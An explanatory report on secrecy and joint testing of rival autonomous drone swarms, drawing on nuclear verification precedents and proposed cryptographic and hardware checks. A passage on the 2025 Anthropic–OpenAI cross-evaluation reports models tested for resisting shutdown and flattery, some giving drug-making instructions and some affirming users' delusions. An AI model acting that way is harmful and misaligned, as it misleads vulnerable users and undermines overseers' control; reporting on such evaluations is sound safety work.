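Ignorance of a rival's software can be dangerous, but it can also make commanders cautious. An admiral who knew that a rival's drones open fire at two kilometres could safely patrol at three. A careful admiral who knew only that the distance was between two and ten kilometres would stay more than ten kilometres away. By reducing that uncertainty, a joint test might lead the two forces to operate closer together. In CSIS's war games, too, players who did not know a rival's AI capabilities sought more diplomatic contact.

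This caution depends on a person recognising the uncertainty, having time to decide, and being able to wait safely. According to Horowitz, people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little once it has disappointed them, until experience teaches them what it can do. The early period is the most dangerous, because overconfident users stop looking for errors. Uncertainty would do little to restrain an admiral who wrongly believed that the software could interpret the behaviour of the rival's drones. The uncertainty that keeps forces apart could also make an encounter more violent, because once two swarms are within range of each other, not knowing when the other side will shoot is a reason to shoot first.

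Secrecy may also prevent a deliberate attack by concealing a weakness. If a test revealed that jamming on one frequency disabled a swarm, the rival might strike before the owner could fix the flaw. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Lindsey and by Slantchev showing that a state may also hide a strength, even at the risk of war, because its opponent could otherwise prepare effective countermeasures. However, a strength cannot deter rivals who do not know about it.

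Horowitz and Scharre warn that even sharing testing methods could help an adversary field more reliable, and therefore more effective, weapons. A more reliable swarm is less likely to start a war by accident but would be more dangerous in a war that somebody chose to start, so whether sharing is worthwhile depends on which kind of war a government fears more.

#### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz, who was a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, offers a different reason to doubt that rivals will drift into automated war. In a 2026 article on nuclear forces, he argues that, all else being equal, nuclear states should be less likely to automate dangerously the more confident they are in their second-strike capability. This is a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government confident in that ability can wait and check a warning, so it would gain little from automating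 its response, and an error could be catastrophic. Governments have more reason to accept errors in return for speed if they fear losing their weapons or leaders in the first minutes.

Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting than the United States does. He links Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers to its weakness in conventional forces. Autocrats may also be tempted because software could replace officers whose loyalty they doubt. But he argues that leaders generally dislike giving up control over escalation and that militaries want full control of their most destructive weapons. Better software could also make a crisis safer if it detected a launch sooner and gave people more time to think.

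The same reasoning might apply to drones, though Horowitz doesn't make that argument. A side that keeps half its swarm out of the adversary's range knows it could still fight after a surprise attack, so it has less reason to let the other half fire on a doubtful signal. A military could arrange this on its own, without revealing any software. Holding drones back would be harder for a small force that needs them all at the front.

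Countries could also become less confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Drones might track mobile missile launchers, and underwater sensors might find submarines as they pass through narrow waters. Horowitz doubts that either would soon make a disarming strike practical, since the launchers would move before an attack arrived and tracking submarines would take enormous numbers of sensors. Some joint tests could still be harmful. If rivals tested a submarine-hunting system together and it worked, the side with the submarines would trust its ability to retaliate less and might automate its nuclear response to compensate.

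Horowitz acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence yet to decide between the optimistic and pessimistic views, because states are only beginning to add modern AI to nuclear systems. The arguments about conventional swarms also rest mostly on analogies, models and small war games. No one has compared crises in which rivals knew how each other's automated weapons behaved with crises in which they did not.

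Some secrets seem to help stability more than others. A navy that hides its missile submarines protects its ability to retaliate, which gives both sides less reason to hurry. Hiding what makes a swarm open fire may give a military some surprise in a war, but in a crisis its rival could set the swarm off by accident.

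## Have rival states ever tested weapons or warning systems together?

Rival states have sometimes let each other take measurements of their nuclear weapons. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1989 American scientists placed a radiation detector above an operational Soviet warhead. But there seems to be no public record of rival states jointly testing opposing autonomous weapons, though two governments could have kept a small trial secret.

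### The nuclear explosions of 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they were complying, but the US Senate had not ratified the treaty. About 160 claims that one side or the other had cheated were on file in Geneva, according to *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table in Los Alamos Science with staff of an American weapons laboratory.

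From 1981 to 1990, American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the limit on nuclear test yields. Seismologists estimated Soviet yields from tremors that reached stations outside the Soviet Union. They used the formula M = A + B log q, where M is the measured magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants based on explosions in Nevada and the Sahara. But hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion of the same size in Kazakhstan looks larger from a distance. For an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the US Air Force's monitoring centre adopted a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, which made some explosions near the limit look like violations.

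The United States preferred to measure explosions on site with a technique called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. The Reagan administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2 for seismic estimates. But the method brought foreign technicians within metres of a bomb, and Soviet officials would consider it only if it revealed nothing about the bomb's design.

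The two governments tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. They set off one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September, and both sides measured each one. A 105-page agreement set the rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The 45 Soviet specialists in Nevada had a fenced compound that Americans could enter only by invitation, and signs near the cables to the bomb warned of deadly force. Each side could search the other's belongings. In July, Soviet inspectors found tools and samples of the test site's soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed. The two sides also exchanged yields and geological data for five earlier explosions each, and an American official said his side had never seen Soviet yields before.

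Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory at the time, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview* that a clever observer could have used the instruments to time events inside the bomb and learn something about its design. He said each side had to allow the agreed measurement while preventing others, and negotiators later spent time on the size of the canister that would hide a bomb's design. Useful information still passed between the two sides, and Hecker thought his conversations with the Soviet scientists must have been worth millions to American intelligence.

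The American cables measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The State Department said the explosion complied with the treaty. The readings are consistent, because a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 could measure a 140-kiloton explosion as anything from 108 to 182 kilotons. But the United States had made less allowance for measurement error when Soviet tests gave readings slightly above the limit.

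On the day of the second explosion, the American government announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive, according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1988). It had probably not finished analysing the results by then. Negotiators spent two more years on the monitoring rules, and the treaty was ratified on 11 December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Hecker said that larger events had made the treaty irrelevant by that time.

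Van der Vink and Paine think measurement was never the main obstacle. They believe opponents of a complete test ban favoured CORRTEX partly because it could not detect a secret test, since someone has to install the cable beforehand. Neither was neutral, as Van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium and Paine for an environmental group that promoted seismic monitoring. But the Office of Technology Assessment had also concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismology. The experiment therefore removed a technical objection to the treaty, but it is less clear how much it changed anyone's mind about Soviet cheating.

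Participants valued the personal contact more. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada and later became Russia's atomic energy minister, called the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists the main result, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

### A warhead in the Black Sea

A private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which employed Paine, arranged the next experiment. It had been working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences since 1986, when they began setting up jointly staffed seismic stations around the Soviet test site. In 1987 the US and Soviet governments had agreed to experiment with ways of checking limits on sea-launched cruise missiles, but nothing had come of it. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011) describes how Cochran and the Soviet physicist Evgeny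 Velikhov organised their own experiment.

On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet teams tried seven methods of detecting a nuclear warhead on the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta with one nuclear-armed missile in its launch tubes. The Americans put a germanium detector, which identifies radioactive materials by their gamma rays, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. It found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and could probably have identified them from four metres away (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990, *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*). Soviet helicopters with neutron detectors found the warhead from about 70 metres. Two other Soviet instruments missed it, one because it could not separate the warhead's signal from the natural radioactivity of the ship's steel. The scientists agreed that shielding could defeat such detectors.

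The American team had permission to record for ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit. By adding periods for setting up and calibrating the detector, they collected about 24 minutes of data. Fetter and colleagues maintained that such measurements do not reveal detailed information about a warhead's design, but Russian weapons laboratories later disagreed. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory compared the data with a library of American designs to find the best match, and Cochran heard that they had identified the warhead's general type. He thought this did no harm to Soviet security, though the data had revealed more than the American team expected.

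Yuli Khariton, a leading weapons designer, later told one of the American observers that Mikhail Gorbachev had ordered the navy to provide the warhead over Khariton's strenuous objections. In 1991, both countries promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons from their surface ships. The promise involved no treaty or inspections, so the experiment did not provide a way to check it. Cochran believed such demonstrations matter because politicians notice them when they would ignore a report.

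### Watching for false alarms

At the end of 1999, governments worried that computers would misread the year 2000 as 1900. In a warning system, this error might look like a missile attack, so the United States invited Russian officers to a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia, United States Reach Agreement on Missile Early Warning Center*, the two countries agreed on the arrangement in September, only months after NATO's air war against Yugoslavia had damaged military relations, and the United States paid for it.

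The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* reports that nineteen Russians sat beside American officers over the New Year. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). They watched data from American radars and satellites, sent through NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, and could consult Moscow on a secure telephone line. If either country's computers had falsely shown an attack, officers from both countries would have been watching the same American data and could have reported that no attack was happening.

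The centre did not test how the two warning systems would interact. Russian officers saw selected American data but did not bring their own system. New Year passed without a nuclear crisis, but it might well have passed safely without the centre. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, told The Washington Times (1999) that the date change made a false signal more likely to trigger a launch, though he expected any failure to be safe. The Pentagon said there was no chance of a deadly miscalculation.

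On 4 June 2000, Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow where both countries would supply data from their own warning systems (The White House, *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Warning Center*, 2000). Cole (2000), in *Strategic Weapons*, reported that neither country would say which sensor had produced the data, and that some of the data might be degraded or limited for security. Blair, an early advocate of the centre, later said that the two systems together would detect launches 20 to 70% better than either alone (The Christian Science Monitor, *US and Russia nukes*). The improvement would have been partly because Russian radars could see launches from the Middle East, while American satellites covered much of the world.

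The centre never opened, and disputes over taxes and legal liability were among the obstacles. The temporary centre had been easier to set up because it used an existing American base and had a deadline that nobody could postpone.

### Exercises and demonstrations

American and Russian officers also practised missile defence together in the late 1990s, and NATO and Russia held similar exercises between 2004 and 2012. These were mainly command-post exercises, in which staffs worked through simulated attacks by a third party. They could reveal problems such as two batteries firing at the same missile, or one side's battery mistaking the other's aircraft for a target. Of these precedents, they came closest to testing for interaction failures. But because both forces were defending against a third party, the exercises could not show how their systems would behave if each were watching the other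 for signs of an attack. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

Another kind of exercise tested rules instead of equipment. In October 1998, American and Russian specialists met in the closed Russian city of Snezhinsk to rehearse inspections under a complete nuclear test ban. One aim, according to *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*, was to find treaty provisions that the two sides might interpret differently. A similar exercise could catch a conflict like the one between the two flight manuals at Überlingen. It would reveal much less about either side's software than a trial would, but it could find only conflicts that follow from the written rules.

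Under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building rules for European security, a country that introduces a new type of major weapon in the region is supposed to show it to the other participating states. Visitors see the equipment and whatever the host chooses to demonstrate. They do not bring their own weapons to test against it, and they could not learn when a drone's software opens fire by watching the drone fly.

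### Comparisons from AI testing

Government institutes that study AI safety have also run joint tests, but mostly among partners. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a pilot in November 2024 described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The institutes tested shared methods on Llama 3.1, a language model that anyone can download, according to slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute. A second exercise in early 2025 covered ten languages and ran into imperfect translations, subjective grading and the limits of automatic scoring. In July 2025, a third tested AI agents, which can plan and use tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists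 participants including Singapore, Japan, Britain, Kenya and the European Commission, but neither China nor Russia.

If friendly institutes struggle to score a public model the same way, two hostile militaries could disagree about whether a system had failed a test even after both had watched it. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as an attack, a warning shot or a safe withdrawal.

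OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, compete for customers. In early summer 2025 each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. The tests covered tendencies such as flattering users, resisting shutdown and helping with misuse. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic ran its tests with some of the external safeguards switched off.

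Neither company's models appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including giving instructions for making drugs, and the Claude models sometimes affirmed users' delusions. Both companies thus let a competitor publish faults in their products. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic soon revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use.

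The exercise shows that competitors can test each other's software without handing over the program itself, since each company could send questions to the other's models and record the answers. Militaries would find this harder to accept than the companies did, because the companies' models were already on sale and any competitor could have studied them as a customer. The companies also looked for faults in each model separately and did not try to learn how their models would react to each other.

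### What made cooperation possible

The nuclear experiments addressed narrow physical questions about how large an explosion was or whether a launcher contained plutonium. Either side could answer them with its own instruments, and could list in advance what those instruments were allowed to record. Similarly, the temporary warning centre only had to establish whether someone had launched a missile.

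Equal access helped, but it wasn't always necessary. In 1988 each side gave the other almost the same access it received, which made it easier for both militaries to accept the risk. The Black Sea experiment exposed only a Soviet warhead, and the Colorado centre relied on American data. In both cases the host had a strong reason to give more than it got. Gorbachev wanted arms control, and the United States had an interest in preventing a computer fault from leading Russia to believe it was under attack.

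All these projects needed support from political leaders who could overrule cautious officials, as Gorbachev overruled Khariton. But the permanent centre planned for Moscow failed even though two presidents had signed an agreement to build it. Shared fears also brought rivals together. Fear of collisions led to the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, and fear of a false warning led to cooperation at the turn of the millennium. The danger of a false warning was just as real after New Year, but the permanent centre had no similar deadline.

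There are too few cases to show which of these conditions is essential. Most also date from a period when relations between Washington and Moscow were improving, so it is hard to tell whether the experiments built trust or growing trust made them possible.

### Why software is harder

In the nuclear experiments, one side's instruments observed the other side's device. Two opposing weapons never reacted to each other, so the experiments are better precedents for verifying compliance than for joint testing. A treaty could set a limit of 150 kilotons because an explosion has a single yield, but no single number measures the danger from two opposing swarms. Testers could choose a number, such as how often a swarm returns fire after a false signal, but it might differ in every situation. Seismologists needed only roughly one correction for each area of a test site to estimate yield.

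Software is also easy to copy. The 1988 tests destroyed the bombs, and the Americans left with only 24 minutes of data from the warhead on the *Slava*, which stayed in its launcher. But a rival with a copy of a swarm's program could keep practising against it, so supervising and timing a joint test would give little protection.

A program also changes faster than the rock at a test site. What each side learned in 1988 about the geology of the other's test site would help it interpret both earlier and later explosions there. By the time OpenAI and Anthropic published their results, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, which it described as substantially better in some of the areas tested (OpenAI, 2025). The Joint Verification Experiment took about eight months from the first exchange of visits to the second explosion. A swarm with monthly software updates would go through about eight versions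 in that time.

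## Could rivals check each other's systems without revealing how they work?

Rivals who keep their software secret may still want to check whether each side's weapons obey an agreed limit, such as a rule that a person must approve every attack. They may also want to check how their systems would behave together. These checks need different methods, because a record proving that a person ordered an attack does not show how two swarms would react to each other.

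### Why inspectors cannot see autonomy

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be fairly easy to inspect. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) writes that inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and under-wing mounts for missiles. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann does not expect those countries to give them up soon. If a treaty allowed remotely controlled weapons but banned autonomous ones, the same drone could be legal or illegal depending on one software setting. Altmann and Sauer pointed out that the drone's owner could change that setting back within minutes of an inspection.

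Reading the software would not solve the problem, even if a state allowed it. Inspectors would have to show that no hidden part of the program lets the drone fire on its own. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) called this "virtually impossible". If the software has learned its behaviour, there may be no line of code to find, because the behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody can easily interpret. Inspection would also reveal how the system works, which is the information a rival most wants.

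Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because they can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and weapons need much higher enrichment than power stations. Computing leaves no comparable trace. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that permitted and prohibited calculations in a data centre look the same to a visitor.

Gubrud and Altmann thought the development of autonomous weapons would be easier to detect than the finished software. They expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive trials under autonomous control, which would be hard to hide. That argument is weaker now that developers can do more of the work in simulators.

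### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking attacks after they happen. Their treaty would require an accountable person to select each target and order each attack, and the state would keep evidence of this. The method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single bit gives a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

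1. The control station records the video and data shown to the operator, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this recording.
2. A "glass box" at the station stores the recording's hash and the time of the order to attack. Unlike a black box, it has hardware and software that every party to the treaty knows.
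3. The station sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the weapon. That box also stores the time at which the weapon fired and a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes and check that the boxes work.
5. Later, the organisation selects some attacks, either at random or because someone has raised doubts about them. The state hands over the original recordings, and the organisation hashes them again to see whether the codes match.

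If a person at the station ordered the attack, the station's time stamp must be earlier than the weapon's. The station's hash in the weapon's box also shows the two were in contact at the time. Gubrud and Altmann say anyone who stole the collected hashes would find only gibberish, but the time stamps would reveal how many attacks a state had made and when.

Altmann sees no large technical or financial obstacle, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks and hashing software is widely used. Random checks could also be quite effective. If a state made 1,000 attacks, 20 of them without human control, and the organisation examined 100 at random, the sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20. The organisation would still have to recognise that the attack's record was false.

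#### Forged inputs

A matching hash proves that nobody has altered a recording since the glass box stored the hash, but the original recording could still be misleading. A state could let software choose the targets and have a soldier press the button each time the software highlighted one. The recording would be authentic and would show a person's hands on the controls. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a camera cannot record whether the commander did so.

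A state could also fake the video of the operator, but it would have to do so before the glass box stored the hash, and the fake would have to match the sensor data. That is harder than forging a recording months later. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too quick for a person, or for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could control. A cheating state could avoid suspicion by delaying its system's reactions, but it would lose much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

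#### Lost wreckage

A drone that explodes on its target destroys the glass box it carries. In the 2024 version of the scheme, the drone sends its data to the control station before it strikes, and the station calculates both hashes. This requires a working radio link, so drones in Ukraine that finish their attacks under jamming would leave no record of their last seconds. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so it could not have sent any data.

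A state could also fail to record an attack and then blame jamming for the missing record. The treaty could prevent this by forbidding any attack without a link, so that a missing record would be a violation. But armies that face heavy jamming would then be unable to use weapons they depend on.

#### Refusal and delay

A state might refuse to hand over its recordings, or claim that an enemy strike had destroyed them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an overview of how states might check agreements about advanced AI, notes that inspectors could presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. A treaty could also make refusal itself a violation. Such a presumption can mislead badly, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors shows, although a request for one recording would be less threatening than a search of a president's palaces.

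Altmann expects the organisation to wait months, though probably not much more than a year, before it asks for recordings, so that the recordings no longer help the enemy. An investigation that late cannot stop a one-second exchange between swarms, but the scheme could help prevent one. If fear of exposure led both sides to keep a person in every decision to fire, neither swarm could return fire at machine speed. This deterrent would be weak against a government that expected to win the war before anyone asked for its records. Altmann would also exempt close-in defences with an automatic mode, even though these react very quickly.

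Gubrud and Altmann's confidence has varied. In their 2013 paper, they called such measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and non-strategic targets, but said that issues of strategic concern might need stronger ones. Two swarms that could start a war would surely count as a strategic concern. Their *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* claims more broadly that records, routine inspections and national intelligence should together persuade every state that cheating is not worth the risk. In 2019 Altmann wrote that the details still needed research, development and testing. He said much the same in 2024, and added that cheating should be studied systematically. No military is publicly known to have fitted a glass box to a weapon.

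### Three ways to run two secret systems together

To learn how two swarms behave together, someone has to run both programs or prove properties of both. No one seems to have published a way to do this with opposing weapons while keeping their software secret, although a classified or little-known one may exist. Techniques from other fields suggest three possible arrangements.

#### A neutral range

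Two governments could fly unarmed swarms against each other in a third country, with a ground computer deciding who would have hit whom, as was done at Camp Roberts. The sensors would be exposed to real sunlight and weather, so a glint might cause a false alarm. But there would be few flights, and even if 30 passed without a simulated shot, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

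Testing at a neutral range would also reveal a lot about both sides' systems. Anyone with a camera and a radio receiver could record the swarms' formations, their signals and the distance at which they attack, and the host's intelligence service would be especially well placed to do so. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union limited the instruments that visitors could use, but in this test each side's drones would need sensors that could also spy on the other side. Either side could cheat by loading less aggressive software than it would use in combat, or by flying manoeuvres meant only to provoke a revealing response.

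#### A shared simulator

To use a shared simulator, the two sides would first agree on which encounters to run, which results to release, and a public program that models flight, weather and radio signals. Each would then load its encrypted weapon software and a model of its sensors. The simulator would run the encounters, release the agreed results, such as how many ended in shooting, and erase everything else.

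Rivals could keep their software secret by running it on trusted hardware, a chip with a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read. The chip can also sign a statement of which program it is running. Companies already use versions of this technology, called confidential computing, to protect data on other people's computers. Rivals would need more assurance, because each would suspect a chip the other had made. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that existing commercial designs would be secure enough. They suggest pairing two processors, one from each side, and locking the device if the outputs differ. The two sides could also build nested protective enclosures.

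Aarne and Petrie also propose that testers examine a random sample of finished devices. If testers examined one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered devices. But a simulator might need only a few chips, and if ten were tampered with, the chance would fall to about 1%. Rivals could instead buy a large batch, choose the simulator's chips at random and take the rest apart.

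Another way to keep the software secret is multi-party computation, which needs no chip that both sides trust. The two sides' own computers work together on data that neither can read. To hide the number 7, for example, a computer could split it into 52 and −45, with the 52 chosen at random, and give one part to each side. Neither part alone reveals the 7, but the two sides can still add hidden numbers if each side adds up the parts it holds.

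*Privacy-Preserving Robustness-Guided Testing* (2026) appears to be the closest published work to a sealed simulator. In it, Koll, Abbas and Rosulek describe a way to test a company's secret design against an outside tester's secret requirement, and they knew of no earlier work on testing of this kind. After each run, the method calculates how close the design came to breaking the requirement and uses that score to choose the next input. The company sees the inputs but not the requirement, the tester sees neither the inputs nor the outputs, and nobody sees the score. Generating a test with up to 100 input values took less than 80 milliseconds, at most about six times as long as without the privacy protection. At that speed, 3,000 tests would take about four minutes to generate, plus the time needed to run them.

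The result is encouraging, but Koll and colleagues tested only one simple vehicle model with steering and acceleration. The model ran on the company's side, outside the encrypted calculation, and the method assumes that both parties follow the rules. A hostile military could submit invented outputs. To prevent this, the two swarms would have to react to each other inside the encrypted calculation, which would take far more computing. Koll and colleagues note that general-purpose methods for such calculations are often too slow in practice unless they are tailored to the task.

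The two sides could also keep their software on their own computers and exchange only simulated moves over a network. *Anonymity and Confidentiality in Secure Distributed Simulation* (2018) discusses linked simulations for owners who are unwilling to run their code elsewhere. This would protect each side's code, but each would still see how the other's swarm responded to every move and could use the record to train a surrogate model.

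Even a perfectly sealed simulator reveals information through its results. Suppose a swarm opens fire at some distance between two and ten kilometres, and the simulator reports only whether it fired. A rival that could choose how close its drones came in each run could halve the range of possible distances each time. After ten runs, it would know the distance to within about eight metres. The two sides could reveal less by fixing the encounters in advance and releasing only one total for the whole batch. A rival might still load a program written only to probe the other side's system, such as one that always stops at five kilometres, so the two sides would also have to limit the number of batches.

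These precautions make the test less useful to honest engineers. If 40 of 3,000 encounters ended in shooting, both sides would know they had a problem, but not which situations caused it. Releasing the details of those 40 encounters could help the engineers fix the fault, but it would also reveal what makes each swarm fire.

#### Peacetime rules only

Rivals could reveal less by testing only how their weapons behave under agreed peacetime rules. For example, a swarm that met another might have to stop three kilometres away, send a warning and wait ten seconds before firing. Each side could write a small program that blocks the weapon software's command to fire until the swarm has followed these rules. They could test these programs together, or even exchange the code, much as aircraft makers share the standard for the collision-avoidance system TCAS, and keep the rest of their software secret.

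Each side would learn little beyond the rules themselves, although an attacker would know it had ten seconds before the other swarm could respond. Either side could cheat by disconnecting the small program. Both would also expect to disconnect it legitimately once a war began, and one side may think a war has begun when the other does not. The tests would not show how the two swarms would behave at that moment.

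### Proving a rule without revealing the program

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend that their colours differ. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to you again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be almost certain that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

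Researchers have begun to apply such proofs to engineering, though none of the studies described here concerns weapons. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) introduces a way to prove that a secret system meets a public specification, building on model checking, which determines whether a system could ever break a given rule. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) describes a working method for showing that a secret electronic circuit does the same job as a known one. It leaves software and machines that act in the physical world to future work. In *A Verifiable Computing Scheme for Encrypted Control Systems* (2024), a small wheeled robot used a related kind of proof to check, in real time, that its remote controller had calculated correctly.

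Proofs of this kind could reduce the need to run two systems together. In the earlier example of two drone forces, the numbers settled because the product of A's multiplier (0.8) and B's (1.1) was below 1. If A proved its multiplier was no higher than 0.85 and B proved its own was no higher than 1.15, both would know the product was at most about 0.98. Each would learn an upper limit for the other's multiplier but not its exact value.

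Proving that a system follows a rule without revealing how it works helps only if rivals already know which rules make an encounter safe. Suppose a swarm's owner proves that it never fires unless its sensors report an attack. The proof would still hold if the swarm mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket and fired. A rule that a person must approve every shot, or that the swarm must wait ten seconds before firing, would be more useful, but it would also be a greater handicap in combat.

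Software that has learned its behaviour is even harder to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that no current method can verify whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation in military use. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, but write in their own names. Cryptography can hide the details of a proof only after someone has found the proof.

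### What research on AI agreements can offer

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns the development of advanced AI in data centres. Baker and colleagues limit their overview to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. States would have to check that declared projects follow the rules and that nobody is running undeclared ones, and Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. They do not assess drones, so the last column of this table is an inference from how drones differ from data centres.

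| Layer | Use in a data centre | Likely use for drones |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they have run | Possible if rivals trust the chip and its owner cannot replace it |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Small, since one drone may carry only a chip or two |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Measured power use must match the declared work | Small, since a change of control mode may hardly affect power use |
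| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Useful, although military secrecy makes reporting riskier |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Useful, if a military lets inspectors question its engineers |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden data centres and violations | Useful, and already in use against foreign weapons |

The technical layers still need a lot of work, even for data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports that controls built into chips may take several years to develop and deploy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. Rival militaries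 can rely on access much less, since they want technical methods so that they can avoid giving it.

Fujimoto and Benz, writing about military AI, call for tools that several countries could use to check each other's systems, and for agreement on which parts of a system inspectors may see. But they say that creating a computing system all the participating countries would trust is an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge.

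### Fielding different software

Even if a joint test were honest and leaked nothing, either side could load different software onto its drones the next day. A cryptographic commitment partly prevents this. Before the test, each side gives the other a hash of its software combined with a secret random number. The rival cannot work out the software from the hash, and the owner cannot later pass off different software as the version it committed to. Without the random number, a rival could identify the contents of a simple file by guessing. For example, if a settings file contained only a firing distance, the rival could hash every plausible distance until one matched.

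The simulator's trusted chip could then confirm that it had run the program in the envelope, and later tests could use the same commitment. Inspectors could check whether the weapons carry the same program by comparing the commitment with the software on a random sample of drones. If a military had put different software on 50 of its 1,000 drones, inspectors who checked 60 would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50. But they would need a trustworthy way to read the software's hash, and the result would be valid only until the next update.

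A trusted chip on each drone could keep reporting which software was running. Aarne and Petrie discuss putting such hardware in military systems but call the idea quite speculative. A state could stop the reports at any time, but Aarne and Petrie think the arrangement could last if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind if the other stopped. They also ask how a rival could confirm that the chip controls the drone without learning too much about the rest of the system. A state might cheat by installing a chip that reports accurately on one computer while another computer controls the weapon.

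Trusted chips could instead enforce the agreement by running only software that both sides had approved. Aarne and Petrie describe similar shared control over updates for AI chips in data centres. For weapons, they ask what would stop a state from replacing the chip with an unrestricted one when war broke out. Each military would also need its rival's permission to fix a flaw in its own swarm's software, and asking might reveal the flaw.

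## Which confidence-building measures have been proposed for autonomous weapons?

Rivals that will not test their software together can still agree on how their weapons should behave when they meet. Proposals for such rules borrow heavily from a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies, which also never let each other inspect their battle plans.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

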